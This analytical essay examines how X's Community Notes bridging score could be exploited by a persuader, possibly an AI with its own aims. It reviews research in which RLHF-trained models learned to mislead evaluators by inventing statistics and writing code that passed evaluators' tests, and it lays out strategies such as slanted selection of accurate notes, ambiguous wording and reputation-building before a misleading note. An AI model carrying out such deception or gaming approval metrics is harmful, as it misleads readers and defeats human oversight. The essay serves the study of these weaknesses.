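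Raters also catch plain errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), which reports an analysis by the Tow Center, describes AI notes that, months into Donald Trump's second term, called him a private citizen or said that his presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters voted against these notes, and they never appeared. Another AI note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. It never won approval, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that is no longer online. A persuader could deliberately propose a false note and spread screenshots of it, since some readers will treat a proposed note as a verdict.

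Anyone who follows the news would notice that a note named the wrong president. Raters may be much worse at noticing that a note leaves out the main condition of a court ruling or cites a medical study for the wrong age group. The Tow Center found many inaccurate AI notes but gave no error rate for the AI notes that raters approved.

X's collaborative notes, which start as AI drafts, offer some evidence that correcting a note also raises its bridging score. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May 2026. The drafting model was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Bridging scores rose most after it adopted suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. Only 285 revisions had enough data for this comparison, and the researchers measured helpfulness without checking whether the new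 claims were true.

The quality of a note's sources is a rough stand-in for its accuracy. Li and Bakker looked up the outlets cited in their field test on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' 3.21. But the site had grades for only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the human writers', and an outlet's grade doesn't measure whether a note describes the article correctly. Raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, but no expert checked the notes.

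For *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, read the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings. Most used neutral language, and 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. Elsewhere in the data, the analysts found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated sites such as RT and Sputnik in approved notes. Some of those links may be harmless, since a note can cite RT to show what RT published, but they show that raters don't automatically reject a note for linking to a propaganda outlet.

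### What training on human approval does to accuracy

Most of these notes came from people or from AI programs not specially trained on ratings. Experiments that trained models to win human approval are a better guide to what a determined persuader might achieve, although none of them used a bridging score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for teaching chatbots to give answers that people prefer. Developers train a reward model to imitate human judgments, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. They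 rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked code with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Everyone earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
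|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval came from the models being more convincing. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison was fair. The trained question-answering model invented statistics, picked passages that seemed to support its answer, and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

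Wen and colleagues had not asked the models to deceive anyone. When they rewarded true correctness instead of a flawed measure of it, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding the flawed measure, and a bridging score is also a flawed measure of correctness.

The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, but later work has found a similar problem when an AI system does the judging. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposed changes to how language models are trained, and a learned judge predicted which proposals would work. When the judge stayed fixed, agreement between its feedback and the real results fell from 0.78 early in training to 0.43 at step 128. By then, 55% of the proposals it rewarded were worse than average, up from 18%. When the judge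 was updated during training, agreement was higher at that step, at 0.62.

A persuader that trained its writer against a fixed simulation of X's raters would probably have the same problem, and its notes would start to fail with real people. It could update the simulation with the new ratings that X publishes. But those ratings only show what people approve of, whereas the updates in the 2026 experiment reflected whether a proposal really worked. Updating on X's ratings could therefore keep the writer's notes popular even if they were misleading.

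Research on political persuasion has found a more direct conflict with accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. An AI checker rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

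One of their methods resembles the way AI note writers choose among drafts. A reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the reply it scored as most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With open-source models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

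False claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and the more they made, the more they got wrong. Training doesn't always reduce accuracy, since training models to imitate conversations that had been persuasive raised accuracy by 4.9 points while persuasion stayed about the same.

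Hackenburg and colleagues' result is less worrying for Community Notes than it first appears. A note has room for only 280 characters, so its writer can't overwhelm readers with claims. A note also has to satisfy people who already disagree with each other, whereas the models in the study had to move one person toward a position.

Bridging may also protect against false notes better than a single evaluator's judgment. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the person judging had a few minutes and no personal stake in the answer. If a false note makes one party look bad, that party's supporters have a reason to look for the mistake, and the note can't pass without support from some of them. This protection should be strongest on partisan subjects and much weaker when neither side has a reason to doubt a claim, as with an obscure scientific finding. False notes probably get through most easily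 in those cases.

No published study has measured the accuracy of notes before and after strong optimization for a bridging score. Miller and colleagues are best placed to do it. They tune the Community Writer to maximize the number of notes approved, and they report its approval rate, speed, views and use of raters' time, but not how many of its notes are true. Some of the material for a test already exists, because on a random tenth of posts the program could submit notes from both of its writing models, one with special training on Community Notes data and one without. Independent experts could check those pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. Both models' notes pass through the same filters, so the comparison would measure the effect of training the writer but not of selecting drafts.

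### When accurate notes fail

In June 2026, a false claim spread widely on X that a late update in the Los Angeles mayoral primary had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and somebody had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. County records were public, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles called the claim false.

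*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), an article on Renée DiResta's website, traces 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the claim, and none had reached Helpful status when the data were downloaded on June 10. AI programs had written 13 of the notes without human help, and these did no better. NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classified nearly all of the notes as deadlocked, so a shortage of ratings wasn't the main problem.

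The formula can easily produce such a deadlock. Suppose there are two camps at −0.5 and +0.5, a baseline of 0.2 and no regularization, and 90% of one camp approves of a corrective note. The note would reach a score of 0.40 with only 30% approval in the other camp, but its note factor would then be 0.6 in size, above the limit of about 0.5. It therefore needs 40% approval in the other camp to be shown. More support in the first camp raises that requirement, which reaches 50% when the first camp is unanimous.

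The same rule kept misleading notes off these posts. None of the eight notes defending the false claim passed. X's collaborative-note tool also produced a draft confirming that results had shown a batch with no additional votes for Pratt. The draft described the screenshot fairly but gave a false impression of the count, which later versions corrected. The draft cited NBC News and Wikipedia, so a rater who judged it by its sources might well have approved it.

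DiResta's article attributes the deadlock to partisan raters who were unwilling to accept the evidence. It also mentions a second possible cause: people who rate a note tend to have seen the post, so they may come mostly from one side. The article doesn't break the ratings down by rater factor, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

Other evidence suggests that this was not an isolated case. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes in their data and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. Only two of those 11 had appeared. They also sampled 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% had a visible note, and those notes took a median of 46 hours to appear. Half of the remaining posts had a proposed note that never got enough support. The other half had no proposed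 note, so faster AI writers might have helped with some of them.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked for the pattern at a much larger scale in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They analyzed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, and estimated the political positions of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament they followed. In every country, the rater factor and note factor tracked the main political divide. They then compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same period, which ran from a month before each election to a week after.

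| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful status | All notes that reached Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status. The gap was widest in the United States, where election notes reached it less than half as often as notes in general. These figures don't prove that accurate notes failed, since people may write worse notes about elections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's stronger argument is based on the formula, under which no note that divides the camps can be rated Helpful, whether or not it is accurate.

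Good evidence seems to help. American notes that cited professional fact-checkers reached Helpful status 21.3% of the time, well above the average, though most still did not reach it. The rate was 26.9% for right-leaning authors and 17.6% for left-leaning ones. Raters may find a fact-check more convincing when it is cited by someone whose side usually distrusts fact-checkers, though the two groups may also have chosen different posts to annotate.

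Bridging can hide controversial subjects outside Community Notes as well. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues explored its effects on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could improve the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but also push down links about controversial topics. Both effects can occur because links that people on both sides value may come from better websites, but are also less likely to be about abortion or immigration.

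Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform may need to take topic into account when ranking if it wants to keep controversial subjects visible. For example, it could compare an article about immigration with other articles about immigration instead of with recipes and football scores. That would restore the topic to the feed, but it wouldn't show which article is accurate. As long as bridging works less well on divisive subjects, a persuader can also take advantage without writing any notes, by posting false claims about an election and expecting many of the corrections to stay hidden.

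## Steering opinion with messages that both sides approve

A persuader can use accurate notes to nudge readers toward a chosen view and still win approval from both sides. This can work when the persuader's aim has nothing to do with left and right, when the wording means different things to different readers, or when each note is fair but the choice of notes is slanted.

### Aims that do not divide left from right

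The bridging score measures disagreement along one axis. If a persuader's aim is unrelated to that axis, left-leaning and right-leaning raters have no particular reason to disagree about notes that advance that aim.

Attitudes to AI are a good example. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, although the parties differed more on regulation. If an AI company, or an AI system with aims of its own, wanted people to worry less, it could write accurate notes on posts that exaggerate AI's harms, such as those that overstate a data center's water use, and ignore posts that exaggerate its benefits. These notes wouldn't contain praise or criticism of either party. Someone who wanted people to worry more could do the reverse.

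Notes that mention AI already do well. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million public ratings and used keywords to sort some of the notes by topic.

| Topic | Average distance from the left-right midpoint | Notes with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.267 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.284 | 21.7% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.438 | 9.0% |
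| Elections | 0.495 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.530 | 6.7% |
| All notes | 0.388 | 10.85% |

Notes about AI and technology reach Helpful status twice as often as notes in general and are almost as close to the political midpoint as notes about scams. Many of them probably just point out that a picture is AI-generated, which is easier to agree on than a claim about AI policy. The figures show that the subject doesn't divide raters much along party lines, but they don't show that persuasive notes about it would reach Helpful status.

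Andreou and Sirivianos also found a second axis of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it to the model reduced the typical error on held-out ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third axis barely helped. The second axis reduced squared error by about 12%, compared with the roughly 4% that Wojcik and colleagues found in 2022. It seems to reflect a general outlook rather than a particular subject. When Andreou and Sirivianos left out all notes about COVID and Ukraine, a second number inferred from people's other ratings still predicted how they would rate the omitted notes. But that number matched the main model's second axis only loosely, so it may not measure institutional trust.

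X's formula has no term for this second divide, but a note that splits raters along it usually fails anyway, because the split lowers approval in both political camps. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those closest to the middle of the second axis and only 11.7% of those furthest out. If half of the left and half of the right reject a note because they distrust its source, the two camps agree, but only 50% of each approves. With the baseline of 0.2 from the earlier examples, the note scores 0.30.

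The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how many raters can oppose an off-axis aim before notes that serve it stop passing. Suppose some raters, spread evenly across left and right, reject every such note, while 90% of the others approve. Without regularization, the note passes if the objectors are no more than a third of raters. With a regularization penalty at every rating, the limit is about a quarter. A persuader could therefore get its notes passed where most people on both sides already lean its way, or where few of them notice what the notes have in common. This would be much harder on a question that divides the public evenly, even if the division has nothing to do with party.

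### Wording that each side reads in its own way

A message can also pass because the two sides understand it differently. Kenneth Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) studies this in election campaigns, treating a vague candidate as a lottery over policies. Voters who dislike risk prefer a known compromise to a candidate who might deliver either extreme, so vagueness loses votes unless enough voters would rather gamble on getting exactly what they want.

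In Shepsle's model, all voters see the same lottery, but real voters may be more optimistic. In survey experiments for *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found that vague positions did not repel voters and sometimes attracted them. When candidates had party labels, people tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but they didn't assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

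Notes have no party labels, so the result applies to them only loosely. Still, it is easy to write a sentence that opposed readers would both accept. Suppose a post praises a new law to protect children from AI chatbots, and someone writes a note saying that the law's effect will depend on how regulators enforce it. Supporters may read this as a call for strict enforcement, and opponents as a warning about overreach. Raters can say whether they found the note helpful and choose from a list of reasons, but the form has no question about what they took the note to mean.

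Ambiguity has a drawback for the persuader too, because a note in which all readers find their own opinion changes nobody's mind. Ambiguity helps mainly when both readings depend on the same assumption, in this case that regulators should have a role at all. It can also produce a record of agreement that somebody later quotes as if it had a more definite meaning.

### Fair notes and a slanted selection

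A persuader could write only fair notes and choose which ones readers see. This seems to be the hardest method to detect, because a rater judges one note at a time and can't mark it down for the notes its author decided not to write. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) makes the general point that bridging algorithms don't address bias by omission, and compares this with a similar weakness in Wikipedia.

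People with strong views can write notes that the formula scores as neutral. Andreou and Sirivianos found 17,926 authors, 9.4% of all strongly partisan raters, whose rating records were clearly partisan but whose notes averaged close to the political midpoint. Most of them probably just write about scams, and nothing suggests that they are manipulating anyone. But a neutral note factor is weak evidence of its author's politics.

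Suppose a persuader can choose among many drafts of one post, all equally likely to pass, and each leans a little toward or away from its aim. If these slants are independent and normally distributed, and the persuader can measure them exactly, the most favorable of 10 drafts will on average lean 1.54 standard deviations further toward its aim than the mean. With 100 drafts, the average is 2.51.

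These assumptions favor the persuader. The table also shows results for a persuader whose estimate of each draft's slant correlates only 0.5 with the true slant. In the last column, the persuader measures slant exactly, but the drafts also differ in predicted approval, independently of slant. The persuader gives slant and predicted approval equal weight.

| Drafts to choose from | Slant with perfect measurement | Slant with imperfect measurement | Slant when also selecting for approval |
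|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.29 |

The last column is the most worrying for bridging. Choosing the best of 100 drafts on the combined measure raises slant and predicted approval by 1.77 standard deviations each, provided that raters don't penalize slant. If they do, more slanted drafts get less approval and the gain shrinks. Drafts from one language model also tend to resemble each other. If their slants correlate at 0.75, every figure in the first column falls by half.

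A standard deviation may also correspond to a very small change in opinion. If the post contains a wrong date and the note corrects it, all 100 drafts will have about the same effect on opinion. The effects can differ more when the writer has to choose among relevant facts. With ten true facts and space for three, there are 120 possible selections. If the facts' slants are independent and normally distributed, the three most favorable average about 1.07 standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation is that of single facts.

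A persuader can also select among posts. If it has one acceptable note for each of 1,000 posts and submits only the most favorable tenth, the submitted notes have an average slant of 1.75 standard deviations, without any rewriting. This method suits AI note writers, which already discard most of the posts and drafts they consider. An outsider who checked the submitted notes one by one would find nothing wrong. To find the bias, the outsider would have to compare them with the notes a neutral writer would have submitted from the same posts.

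### The theory of persuading a group

Economists have studied how an interested party can persuade people who must jointly consent to something. The basic method comes from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which a sender chooses in advance how to test a proposal and must then reveal the result.

Suppose a proposal has a 30% chance of being good, and a single voter will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. The sender's best test gives a favorable result for every good proposal and for just enough bad ones that a proposal with a favorable result has a 50% chance of being good. The voter then approves 60% of the time, although only 30% of proposals are good. If the voter requires a 75% chance instead, the sender has to use a more accurate test, and the voter approves only 40% of the time. In this simple case, the approval rate is the initial chance divided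 by the voter's threshold.

With several voters, the sender can also exploit differences in their preferences. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which three voters decide on a proposal by majority rule and three states of the world are equally likely. Rejecting the proposal gives everyone a payoff of zero. Approving it gives the following payoffs.

| | State a | State b | State c |
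|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Voter B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Voter C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Without information, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If they all knew the true state, two of the three would vote no. But a politician who wants the proposal to pass can run a test that only rules out one of the false states. If the test rules out state c, voters A and B each expect to gain 0.05 and outvote C. Each of the other two results persuades a different pair in the same way, so the proposal always passes, even though every voter expects to lose 0.3 before the test is run. A unanimity rule would prevent this, because the three payoffs add up to −0.9 in every state, so at least one voter always expects a loss.

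A bridging score might not prevent this kind of steering. Suppose voters like A, B and C each make up a third of the left and a third of the right. Two thirds of each camp then approve every message. With a baseline of 0.2, each message scores 0.47 without regularization and about 0.41 if the penalty applies at every rating, so it passes either way. Requiring agreement between left and right gives no protection here, because the voters whose interests conflict are split evenly between the two camps.

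Alonso and Câmara prove a more general version. If a proposal needs all *n* votes, the politician's influence leaves no voter worse off in expectation than they would be with no information. If it needs only *k* < *n* votes, at least *n* − *k* + 1 voters are no better off, and some or all of them may be worse off.

A stricter voting rule produces better information when voters agree on which situations make the proposal more attractive, even if some need more convincing than others. Requiring another vote then has the same effect as giving the decision to a more skeptical person, so the politician has to run a more revealing test. If the voters would also agree on the decision once they knew all the facts, each of them does at least as well under unanimity as under any weaker rule. If they would still disagree, a very strict rule may block proposals that many of them would have liked.

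Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, examine who benefits when approval must be unanimous. Their voters each care about a different aspect of a project, as several regulators might. When the sender can base each voter's evidence on all the aspects together, the most demanding voters end up indifferent between approval and rejection, while the more lenient ones benefit from the demanding voters' presence. When each voter's evidence concerns only that voter's own aspect, the sender may tell the most demanding voters the whole truth about the aspects they care about. The most lenient voters then always approve, because the demanding voters' informed approval reassures them.

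When approval requires less than unanimity, the protection can disappear. Bardhi and Guo find that if the sender can tailor private messages using all the aspects together, the project passes with certainty, whatever its quality. This should concern anyone who relies on a bridging rule to check an AI that also talks to people privately, because a public note can be approved with much less than unanimity in either camp.

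Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, finds that an expert can lower every voter's expected welfare through talk alone, without a formal test or any obligation to tell the truth. This can happen under any voting rule that allows cycles, in which a group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Jeong (2018), in *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers*, shows that an expert's message can lead voters to disregard their private information, even when they know the expert is biased.

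These models describe votes on a proposal, whereas raters only say whether a note is helpful. The models also assume very careful voters. In the first example, the voter knows that half of all favorable results come from bad proposals and allows for it. Someone who took each favorable result as proof would be wrong half the time. Readers of a note, by contrast, don't know how many drafts its author threw away, or why. The reassuring finding about unanimity depends on voters being this careful, so it might not hold even on a platform that required every rater's approval.

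### AI that drafts consensus statements

Some AI systems are designed to write statements that people on both sides will approve. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule chose a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticized that statement, and the system revised it.

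Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. So some participants changed their views as well as approving of the text. This may be what a mediator should achieve, but it gives whoever controls the drafts some influence over the position the group reaches.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, criticize the design for this reason. The vote in the Habermas Machine is fair, but it covers only statements the model has already written. The model decides which opinions to emphasize and which compromises to offer, and those choices are hard to inspect. Blair and Larson call this a new form of agenda control.

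Their alternative builds fairness into how the statement is written. A language model simulates each participant by estimating how likely that person would be to write each next word. A search then looks for the statement that maximizes the lowest total score among participants. In their tests, the least satisfied participant fared better than under the Habermas Machine, though the scores came from the models simulating the participants.

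They also describe a method that chooses statements at random, with probabilities that maximize the product of the participants' expected scores. This guarantees that no subgroup could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own. A subgroup with 40% of the participants, for example, would control 40% of the probability. In a bridging system, a camp can block a statement but has no guaranteed share of what appears.

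Fair scoring doesn't remove agenda control entirely. To keep the search manageable, a base model can generate a short list of likely next words at each step, and the method can choose only from that list. If the base model never generates the words for a particular compromise, the participants won't get to consider it.

Participants can also try to steer these systems. In the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to study contributions written to manipulate the drafting model rather than to express an opinion. Their success depended on the balance of opinion in the group and on the rhetoric used. Gudiño-Rosero also tested a defense that filters suspicious contributions, converts opinions into a structured form, and trains the model to resist manipulation. This defense addresses attacks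 by participants, but an operator who wanted a particular consensus could leave it in place and change the model.

### X's pilot for posts

In June 2025, X began to extend bridging from notes to ordinary posts. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), a small number of Community Notes contributors in the United States, some of them chosen to cover a range of viewpoints, would rate posts that had begun to attract likes. They could say, for instance, whether a post helped unify people or was just funny. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm to find posts that people with different perspectives like. Keith Coleman, the X vice president in charge, said the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues".

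On July 24, X announced that a post with good enough ratings would now carry a message saying that people from different perspectives seemed to like it. Only other participants in the pilot could see the message. According to Social Media Today, X had said at the launch that the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help to "spotlight" posts.

X does not seem to have announced a wider launch since then, and its main feed still ranks posts differently. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes how X's recommender predicts different kinds of engagement, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. X released a new version of the code in January 2026 and new weights in August. The weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5, but the recommender still adds up the weighted predictions.

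If X revived the idea of labeling posts that both sides like, the labels would be more useful to a persuader than notes are. A note has to address a claim in somebody else's post, and raters can ask whether it is correct, whereas a post can simply state an opinion. The label would also tell readers what other people think, which may matter more to them than the argument. Ovadya and Thorburn see a benefit in this, because people often overestimate how much their opponents disagree with them, and correcting that can reduce hostility without changing anyone's own beliefs. But the label would have the same effect if a persuader had written the post to earn it.

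### How far approved messages move opinion

People can approve of a message without being persuaded by it. The best field evidence comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during the 2024 US election campaign and its aftermath. A browser extension assigned each person to the normal feed or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative, "diverse approval", replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable and engaging.

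Across all five alternatives, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points. The effect of diverse approval alone was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The new feeds had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

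These small effects suggest that a feed full of agreeable posts doesn't transform people's politics. But nobody selected the posts to promote a particular opinion, and Stray and colleagues measured feelings about the parties, not positions on issues. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

Corrections may have a larger effect on specific beliefs. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a review of 30 studies in which fact-checking moved political beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Those studies measured beliefs close to the subject of the fact-check. A persuader who wants to change a broader attitude, such as trust in AI companies, would need readers to generalize from many small corrections. Hackenburg and colleagues found their largest effects in conversations, where a model can answer a person's objections. Notes can't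 do this, though a long campaign could repeat a small effect many times.

Competition between authors protects against slanted selection better than the bridging score does. If one writer corrects only the posts that exaggerate the harms of AI, another can correct the ones that exaggerate its benefits. Writing more drafts also brings diminishing returns. A persuader who picks the most slanted of 100 drafts shifts the slant by 2.51 standard deviations, and a rival who picks the most slanted of 10 in the opposite direction shifts it by 1.54. If readers see equal numbers of both, the average slant is less than half a standard deviation in the persuader's favor.

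Competition from rival authors works best on subjects that already have two sides. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fall on their author's own side of the left-right axis, so a left-wing campaign will face plenty of right-wing authors who want to write the notes it leaves out. Authors' positions correlate less with those of their notes on the second axis (0.36) than on the first (0.54). On a subject such as AI, there may be no organized opposition to a slow shift in emphasis, especially if few people have noticed it. Competition also helps less if the rival authors are AI programs built on the same model, since they may all leave out the same things.

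A further objection is that shared approval often reflects real agreement. If Republicans and Democrats both worry about AI, they should be able to see that they have this in common, and a writer who points it out hasn't manipulated anyone. The same note would inform readers equally well whether it came from a sincere author or a persuader. Whether the agreement is real depends on whether people would still approve if they knew what the author had left out, not on who first drew attention to it.

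That test is hard to apply because raters don't see the missing facts, but it helps identify the step where a persuader is most likely to fail. In the Pew survey, the two parties were equally concerned about AI but differed over regulation. A writer could win approval from both with a long series of accurate notes about the risks, then add one that treats a particular law as the obvious response. Raters who dislike the law have a reason to reject that last note, and bridging should stop it if enough of them notice. But the earlier notes would already have passed, and the writer could skip the last one and let readers draw the conclusion themselves.

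## What time, volume and reputation add

Besides writing accurate but slanted notes, a patient persuader can earn trust with good notes and use that trust later for a misleading one. Economists have studied this strategy since the 1980s.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Promises can't establish trustworthiness in this model, so people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser therefore has a reason to be helpful for a while, and Sobel works out when the adviser gains more by exploiting the trust this builds.

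Suppose a listener thinks an adviser is as likely to be honest as hostile, expects a hostile adviser to lie half the time, and later learns whether each statement was true. Each true statement doubles the odds that the adviser is honest, so after five the odds are 32 to 1, or a 97% probability. A single lie ends all trust. If a lie gains a hostile adviser 20 times as much just before an election as on an ordinary day, the adviser should tell the truth until then, provided it expects the listener to still be there.

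The five true statements build trust only because the listener expects a hostile adviser to start lying early. If the listener knew that a patient hostile adviser would wait, those statements would carry no information, because an honest adviser and a hostile one would both make them.

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers, such as financial gurus, whose information is imperfect. The public can't easily tell a lie from an honest mistake, so a dishonest adviser can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

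In the example, suppose an honest adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and a hostile one, which lies half the time, is wrong 50% of the time. Each correct statement now multiplies the odds that the adviser is honest by 1.8, and each wrong one divides them by five. Starting from even odds, ten correct statements raise them to 357 to 1. One lie then reduces them to 71 to 1, which leaves the listener 98.6% confident that the adviser is honest. An adviser that lied in one statement out of five would be wrong 26% of the time, and its reputation would still slowly rise. To catch it, the listener would have to consider that it might lie occasionally and check a long record.

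*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who always wants to push a decision in the same direction, which is closer to a persuader's position. In the last round, this adviser has no reputation left to protect and recommends its own side. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely and an honest adviser is right 90% of the time. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest, the recommendation raises the listener's belief in the recommended possibility from 50% to 63%. If that chance is 90%, the belief rises to 83%.

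In all these models, reputation depends on whether statements turn out to be true. But on X, a writer's record depends on whether raters approved of its notes, so a false note improves the record if raters approve of it.

### The rewards for a good record on X

X lets AI note writers with good records submit more notes, choose from more posts and see more data. A good record doesn't directly raise the score of a writer's next note, because the bridging formula has no term for the author.

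X measures the record by the hit rate, which is the number of notes with Helpful status minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all notes, including undecided ones. It calculates this over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalizing writers for covering posts that few people see. Miller and colleagues publish the formula that turns the hit rate into a daily quota.

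| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Quota × hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 (the maximum) | 100 |

The last column is roughly the net number of Helpful notes per day, if every note counts toward the rate. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% raises that number twentyfold.

A new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes with working links, no abuse and acceptable ClaimOpinion scores. This is a minor obstacle. Of the 65 accounts that started, 32 went on to submit notes to raters, and only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. The others did not finish or never used their access.

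The writer then starts with ten notes a day, and its quota can't exceed five times its daily average over the last 30 days. If that average includes days before the account existed, a persuader that used its full quota and kept its hit rate at 20% would reach 500 notes a day in about five weeks. It might struggle to keep its hit rate that high, since the 24 AI accounts that the R Street Institute studied averaged about 16%.

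A good record also opens larger feeds of posts.

| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a Helpful human note that the feed includes | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% | None beyond the trial |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, no more than 10% rated not helpful |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% | Same as Large |
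| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% | Same, plus a net 100 Helpful notes in 90 days |

The net total of 100 Helpful notes also gives the writer access to real-time ratings from each side.

A larger feed gives a persuader more room to select for slant. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier post-selection example, a persuader that submits the 50 most favorable notes from the small feed each day gets an average slant of 1.68 standard deviations. With the XXL feed and a daily quota of 500, it can fill the quota with notes that have an average slant of 2.41. The real gain would be smaller, because the persuader also has to choose posts on which its notes are likely to pass.

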